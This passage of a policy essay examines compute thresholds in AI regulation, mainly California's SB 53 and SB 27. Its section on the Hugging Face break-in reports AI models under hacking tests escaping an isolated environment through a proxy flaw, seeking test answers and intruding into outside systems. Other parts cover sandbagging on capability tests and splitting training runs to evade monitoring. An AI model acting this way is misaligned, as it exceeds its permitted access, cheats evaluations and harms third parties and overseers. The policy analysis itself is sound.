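Lifland and colleagues support the bill and think it could, optimistically, gain about a year for safety research and international negotiations. They have advised one of the organisations sponsoring it, so their criticisms are stronger evidence than their praise. They worry most that a company could do its research with models below 10²⁵ FLOP, which the bill exempts. They think algorithms are improving so fast that a new model just under the threshold could beat the older, larger ones that the waiting period allows.

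That seems too pessimistic if algorithms are the only cause. To match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with a 10²⁵ FLOP one, a developer needs a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which takes two years if efficiency improves tenfold a year and more than a year even if it improves sixtyfold. Distillation could be much faster, because the company can use its own large model as a teacher. Either way, the exemption requires someone to judge how useful a 10²⁵ FLOP model is for research, a difficulty that a cap on shares was supposed to avoid. Lifland and colleagues sensibly recommend removing or revising the exemption.

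The monthly reports share a weakness with earlier forms, because the bill measures operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company has two equal groups of identical chips, one for research and one for customers. If it could count research by the operations completed, at 20 per cent of peak speed, and customer service at full peak speed, research would appear to take 17 per cent of its compute instead of half. Independent checks of the reports would become compulsory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Counting chip-hours by a fixed method, adjusted for the type of chip, would be cruder but harder to manipulate.

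Research might also move elsewhere. A startup could use a leading company's newest model to do AI research without any waiting period, and the results might then reach the leading company.

Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 because he considers the situation urgent. He would not have endorsed it a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly. Some OpenAI staff support the bill, while one who posts as roon has mixed feelings about capping fractions of compute. The bill may never take effect, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

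### Whether compute should be the measure at all

The strongest defenders of compute thresholds argue that a threshold should serve only as a filter and that regulators need a way to update it. Pistillo and colleagues (2025) take this position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, as do Heim and Koessler, though the two papers are not quite independent because Heim co-wrote both.

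Part of Pistillo and colleagues' argument is that a developer can estimate compute before there is a model to test. They also argue that surprises are more likely in models larger than any before. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared quite suddenly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, it makes sense to look first at the models that have used the most compute.

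Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, adds that the alternatives are worse for small companies. Without a filter, a government looking for dangerous models has to test every model, including thousands that could not be dangerous. The article recommends setting a threshold just above the models known to be safe, testing the next generation, and raising the threshold if nothing alarming turns up.

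Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that governments were relying on a relationship between compute and risk that they did not understand. Hooker collected examples of small models that beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and pointed out that better data, post-training and extra compute at the time of use all raise capability while adding little to training compute. Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, and that governments that insisted on thresholds should at least update them as the field changes and combine them with other measures in an index. Joshua Achiam, known for safety work at OpenAI, also rejects compute as the basis for regulation.

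Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether the law should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts he then appointed, found compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which is to select models for testing. A threshold can select many harmless models without doing much damage, because the tests will clear them. This answers the complaint that large models are often safe, but not the complaint that small models can be dangerous, since a model below the threshold is never tested.

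Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker on that point. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew. By 2025, xAI was reportedly using as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Transformer's defence had already allowed for this, and suggested counting reinforcement learning and perhaps inference as well. California's law counts later training by the developer.

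The disagreement is smaller than it looks because a compute limit can serve two different aims. Compute is still a good filter for finding out what the newest models can do, but Hooker's examples show that limiting it won't keep a known capability away from everyone who might build it.

### Company size, spending and capability tests

Every substitute for compute has gaps of its own.

| Measure | When a regulator can know it | How K could escape |
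|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | An efficient or distilled model |
| Company revenue | Each year | A developer with investors but few customers |
| Research spending | Each year | A small team using published methods |
| Number of users | After release | A model that a few criminals run privately |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Poor elicitation, or a model nobody tests |

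A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects startups, but revenue has little to do with danger. By spring 2025, the company Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion and had no product to sell. SB 53's heavier duties would not apply to such a company, whatever it built. Research spending is a better measure in this respect, and Anthropic's proposal and SB 27 both use it.

A Michigan bill uses spending instead of compute as its threshold. According to Reason, it covers any company that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024. As chips get cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold allows more compute. Inflation has the opposite effect, but it is much slower.

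User numbers suit harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice from a widely used chatbot. They are nearly useless for K, since one attacker is enough. Heim and Koessler also object, as does Transformer, that nobody can count users before a model is released.

Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which adjusts a training run's compute for the efficiency of its methods. A limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP "with the methods of the test year" would tighten automatically as methods improved. Effective compute is the right quantity to limit in theory, but the developer would have to know how much more efficient its methods became each year, and the best outside estimates of that gain differ by a factor of 20.

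Only capability tests check for K directly. They also cost the most and give results last, so they work better as the second stage of a rule than as the first. Heim and Koessler suggest using them alongside compute to avoid missing the most capable models, and early versions of SB 1047 covered any model that performed as well as those above its compute threshold. Transformer calls that clause "a bit of a fudge", since someone still has to decide which models to compare.

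The way a law combines its measures matters as much as the choice of measures. Anthropic's framework and SB 27 cover only developers that are both above the compute threshold and rich. This exempts small companies and suits SB 27, since automated research needs many chips, but it leaves a gap for K. A rule that required either measure instead of both would apply to any model with a lot of compute or worrying test results, whoever made it.

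The regulator in the example could build such a rule for K. Developers would report every run above 10²³ FLOP. Each reported model would get a day of tests on simpler networks, and only those that made real progress would get the full month of testing. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP would also get the full test if it did as well on public hacking tests as models already known to have K. Because developers could make a model underperform on the one-day tests, the regulator would have to choose some models at random for full testing. The result would determine whether a developer may release the model or must secure it.

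Such a rule does not answer Barnett's objection that a model with K may be too hard to contain once it exists. But a government that decided before training would have to rely on the two estimates alone, and they differ by a factor of 40.

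## Checking whether a limit still works

A compute limit can fail even if everyone obeys it, because developers need less compute to build dangerous models as methods improve, while the legal limit stays the same until someone changes it. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, in force since 2026, is the best test so far of how well a government notices when a limit stops working. In the threshold's first year, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and the law did not require a report. Anthropic then disclosed that many of its models were below the threshold.

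### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one public and one unreleased, could hack. It had reduced or switched off their usual safety restrictions for the test. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes what happened next.

The models were working in an isolated environment that connected to the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays traffic. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to get out. They inferred that answers to the test might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then obtained login credentials, took over other people's computers and got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Between 9 and 13 July, they carried out 17,600 hacking actions.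 Most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but far more slowly.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three similar incidents. In each, a mistake in the test setup had let a Claude model reach the internet, and the model had then gained access to an outside organisation's systems.

California's SB 53, which contains the 10²⁶ threshold, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But the state said that OpenAI's break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

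### Why the law did not apply

SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model (one above the compute threshold) and fits one of four definitions. The definitions below come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

| Type of incident | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's parameters, and this causes death or injury | No |
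| A catastrophic risk causes harm, where catastrophic means over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the harm was not on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

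Only the last definition can apply when nobody has been harmed. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking, not their willingness to deceive or escape, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the models got out by exploiting a software flaw, and it is debatable whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI.

The definition of an incident therefore excluded the break-in, whatever the models' training compute. The compute threshold might also have excluded it, but the Assembly's paper gives no compute figure for either model. In September, Governor Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which also treats the definition as the problem. It directed officials to study a wider definition that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. It did not mention the compute threshold.

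The gap was partly deliberate, because legislators responded to SB 53's opponents by limiting some types of incident to those that actually cause harm before passing the bill. Pho reports that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that a month after the break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed.

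The table shows when a developer would have to report a similar break-in if California changed the threshold, the definition or both.

| Change to SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ | Model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None | No report | No report |
| Threshold lowered to 10²⁵ | No report | No report |
| Definition widened | Report | No report |
| Both | Report | Report |

Widening the definition would have required OpenAI to report, but only if at least one of the models was above 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold alone would not have been enough.

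There is a good case for removing the compute threshold from this incident-reporting duty. The duty places little burden on a developer unless its model does something serious, in which case the state needs to know regardless of how much compute the model used. SB 53 already encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Making those reports compulsory would also show the state what these models can do. Small developers might not notice an incident, though. Even in OpenAI's case, it was Hugging Face that detected the intrusion.

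### Claude models below the threshold

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that some of these were at the frontier.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in a database of AI laws, includes a finding that the state may one day need legislation for models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier". California's legislators seem to have assumed that the best models from the biggest companies would stay above the threshold. McCandlish's statement means that some of those models were already below it in the law's first year.

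SB 53 requires no transparency report, summary of risk tests or incident report for a model below the threshold. Anthropic still has duties for any larger models it has trained. But if one of the most capable models in the world fell below the threshold, Anthropic could lawfully release it without giving the state any information about the model's dangers.

McCandlish did not give a total for each model, so the statement is of limited use for choosing a new threshold. A threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cover a model that used 9 × 10²⁵ but miss one that used 2 × 10²⁵. McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. For the hypothetical project in the section on counting, the strictest rules gave 2.2 times as much compute as the loosest. At that ratio, a model that used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the loosest rules would have used 1.3 × 10²⁶ under the strictest, which is above California's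 threshold.

Anthropic also has an interest in the subject. It has proposed a federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and evidence that 10²⁶ misses frontier models supports that proposal. Building such models with relatively little compute also makes the company look efficient. But a lower threshold would put more of Anthropic's own models under the law. The statement is probably true but incomplete, and a regulator should ask for the totals before relying on it.

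### What California's review recommends

Newsom's order led to a review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state published on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts and the emergency services office. The Governor of California's summary of the recommendations would change the law's scope in three ways:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.
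- Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. SB 53's transparency reports are due only when a developer releases a model.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.

None of the recommendations in the summary includes a compute figure. If the baseline standards applied to every AI company, California would no longer need a threshold to decide who must follow them, but the standards would also cover a two-person startup that adapts somebody else's model. Standards that such a company could afford to meet would probably be too weak for OpenAI, so legislators would still need some way to distinguish between the two.

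AB 1, the first bill to follow the review, keeps a compute threshold. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced it on 7 December in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), with the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill would cover more companies and more of the development process. Mowshowitz adds that it would treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk, and that both AB 1 and SB 27, the bill to cap research compute, go further than the review in places. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

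AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which should cover many of the models that McCandlish described. But a tenfold cut offsets only about one year of progress if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and about two years if it improves threefold. After that, the state would have to cut the threshold again.

An early failure doesn't necessarily mean passing SB 53 was a mistake. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one California still has to make. That is a reasonable defence of a provisional threshold, provided the state receives the evidence needed to revise it.

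### Signs that a limit has slipped

Several warning signs could show a regulator that a limit is too high before a disaster happens, but each depends on somebody keeping the right record.

| Sign | Record that would reveal it | Position in California |
|---|---|---|
| A model below the limit passes a dangerous-capability test | Test results and training compute for the same models, including small ones | Developers need not report either below the threshold |
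| Some of the most capable models are below the limit | Training compute for the models with the best scores | Developers choose whether to disclose it |
| Cheap copies follow the first model more quickly | Dates on which different models passed the same test, with their compute | Outside testers publish dates and scores, but rarely compute |
| Developers cluster just below the limit | Compute totals on both sides of it | The state does not collect them |
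| A model below the limit causes an incident | Incident reports for models of every size | Voluntary below the threshold |

A dangerous test result from a model below the limit is the clearest sign that the limit no longer works, because one sound result is enough to show it. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may already have missed such a model. GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that can build working exploits, may share a base with GLM-5, whose pretraining used about a fifteenth of that threshold. If so, Z.ai would have had to use more than 13 times as much compute on later training as on pretraining to cross it. Before concluding that the limit has failed, a regulator should check whether the developer distilled the model from a larger one. If it did, the limit might still cover whoever first creates the capability, but not the people who copy it.

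A shorter lag between the first model and its copies means less time to prepare defences. The UK AI Security Institute found that this lag shortened for hacking between 2025 and mid-2026 and then stayed about the same. The lag alone does not show that a compute limit has failed. Suppose the first model with K used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and an open-weight model matched it six months later. If the second model used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁶ would still cover it. If it used 10²⁵, the threshold would be ten times too high.

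A regulator can look for clustering by comparing the number of models just below the limit with the number just above. Economists look for the same pattern around tax thresholds. Smaller models are more common, so there should be more models just below the limit even if nobody is avoiding the law. If models become four times as common with each tenfold cut in compute, there should be about 1.5 times as many between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP as between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶. With ten models in the upper band, a regulator would expect about 15 in the lower one. Finding 40 would be suspicious, particularly if the excess appeared only after the law took effect.

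Outside estimates are too rough for this comparison. Even the estimates Epoch AI grades highest can be off by a factor of three either way, and each of these bands covers only a factor of two. Developers' own totals could also mislead, because under a rule like Europe's, which accepts errors of up to 30 per cent, they could cluster even if nobody had changed a training run. A regulator could check for this using the inputs behind each total, such as tokens, active parameters and chip-hours.

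Developers can also end up below a limit because smaller models are cheaper to run or because they have no more chips. McCandlish's statement is therefore not evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the law. Without compute totals, nobody outside the company can tell whether its models were close to the threshold.

California's yearly review of the threshold, which begins in January 2027, is unlikely to collect companies' compute totals. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* form invites the public to comment on the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but asks people not to include confidential or proprietary information.

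The Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents every year. The Hugging Face break-in did not qualify as one, so the first summary could leave out the most important incident of 2026.

Independent inspectors could help with both problems. In September, Newsom signed a law that sets up a system for certifying organisations to assess AI models, and the order gives state officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria. If these organisations worked inside AI companies, as the order asked officials to consider, they could check compute totals without publishing them.

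### Ways to revise a limit

When the evidence shows that a limit is wrong, somebody needs the power to change it. There are four main ways to arrange this.

| Method | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review on a fixed date | SB 53's yearly advice to the legislature | Elected representatives decide, and developers get notice | The limit stays the same until a new law passes |
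| Power for a regulator to amend the number | EU AI Act | Faster than legislation | The regulator may lack evidence or give in to pressure |
| Automatic formula | Dividing the limit by three every year | Nobody has to take a decision | Errors grow every year |
| Designation by capability | The EU's power to add smaller models | Applies directly to dangerous models | Somebody has to find and test the model first |

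Reviews on a fixed schedule are slow compared with the technology. Legislators settled the text of SB 53 in September 2025, and the first advice on its definitions is due about 16 months later. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about twentyfold in that time. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, it falls more than fourfold. Passing a new law then takes more months.

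The European Commission can act faster. Under the AI Act, it must amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms. It does this through a delegated act, which changes specified details of a law without reopening the whole law. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

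California has considered giving a regulator similar power several times. An earlier version of SB 53 gave it to the attorney general, but legislators cut that provision. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the vetoed 2024 bill would have let a state agency set the compute threshold. If the agency had not acted by January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in place. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, includes a 10²⁶ threshold that a commission could adjust and a separate capability test.

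Critics can reasonably object that an agency with this power could extend a law to companies that legislators never meant to cover, and that developers cannot plan around a number that may change. However, the Reason Foundation, which praises SB 53 for staying narrow, also argues that a flexible scope would help keep state laws consistent with each other until there is a federal law.

An automatic formula avoids both delay and lobbying over each change, but it has to assume a rate of progress. Suppose a law starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and divides the limit by three every year. After three years, the limit is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency actually improved tenfold a year, the limit should have been 10²³ FLOP, so it is 37 times too high. If the formula had assumed a tenfold gain and the real one was threefold, the limit would be 37 times too low. SB 1047's automatic adjustment only raised its dollar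 amounts with inflation. This would have slightly loosened its cost tests each year, although progress in algorithms was a reason to tighten them.

A better formula could use test results instead of a guess about progress. For example, a law could set the reporting threshold at a tenth of the smallest amount of compute used to train any model that has passed the test for K. If the first model to pass was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP if a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP passed later. The threshold would update automatically, but this would require records linking each model's training compute to its test results, which no government yet keeps.

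Designation by capability does not depend on a compute estimate. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a law firm's summary of the state's 2025 expert report, describes a system that would assess a model by what it can do, who has access to it, where people use it and how it behaves under hostile testing. A small model that helped to design malware would attract scrutiny, while a large one that only analysed business data might not. The main difficulty is that if a regulator designated an open-weight model after its release, the developer would have new duties, but everyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

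A reporting duty would probably work best with a limit that falls automatically unless a regulator publishes a reason to stop it, together with a power to designate smaller models. Delay would then make the law stricter, but a law that was too strict would only require some unnecessary forms. Automatic cuts would be much harder to justify for a ban, because each one would rely on an assumed rate of progress to outlaw more research. A legislature or regulator should have to approve each cut to a ban's limit, even though this is slower.

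### When compute limits become unworkable

If the compute requirement keeps falling, no way of revising a limit can keep it working forever. Barnett describes how governments could lose all ability to restrain AI. The system Barnett considers is based on MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban large training runs, monitor data centres and limit research. The system would also track new chips and let rival states inspect one another.

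Barnett lists 15 ways such a system can fail, and four of them concern the threshold itself. First, better algorithms can bring dangerous models below it. Second, entirely new methods or heavy use of inference compute can do the same. Third, developers can spread a training run across many small clusters. Fourth, governments can fail to stop the research that makes any of this possible. Barnett rates the first two as almost impossible to reverse and the other two as difficult.

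As a government lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, it has to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. In Barnett's example of the end point, somebody can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. How soon K would approach that point depends on the yearly gain in efficiency. The table starts from the central estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumes that the chips run for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

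| Hardware that could train a model with K in a year | Gain of 3 a year | Gain of 10 a year | Gain of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered | 5 years | 2.4 years | 16 months |
| One A100 chip | 8.6 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |

Spreading a run across many clusters could bring the first date forward. At the start, about 250 clusters of 16 H100s could together supply enough compute for K in a year, if developers could connect them without losing much speed. After two years of tenfold annual gains, three clusters would be enough. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A lower size limit would mean inspecting many more places, and a skilled developer might be able to disguise the traffic.

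Restricting research could slow the fall in the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. Governments might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett considers this more practical because few people can advance the frontier. The interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did most of the research. This concern is pressing because METR found that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic.

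Barnett concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open, because nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return is near.

This argument applies much more to bans than to reporting laws. Barnett says the proposed measures are less useful to governments that would accept a lower level of assurance, including those that rely on reports from companies. A reporting threshold becomes less useful only gradually, because the largest developers still cross it.

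The dates in the table could also be too early. They assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate even if governments ban large training runs, but the work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that such a ban might slow it. Nobody knows how much further developers could get with small experiments.

Another objection is that early action is itself burdensome. Barnett expects the recommended steps to impose relatively little burden today. That is plausible for tracking new chips, since so few companies make them, but much less plausible for restricting what computer scientists may study or publish.

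Governments can also prepare for a capability to spread instead of trying to prevent it, though preparation is more practical for hacking than for pathogens. Barnett's case for acting early is therefore strongest for dangers that people cannot defend against before copies of the first model appear.
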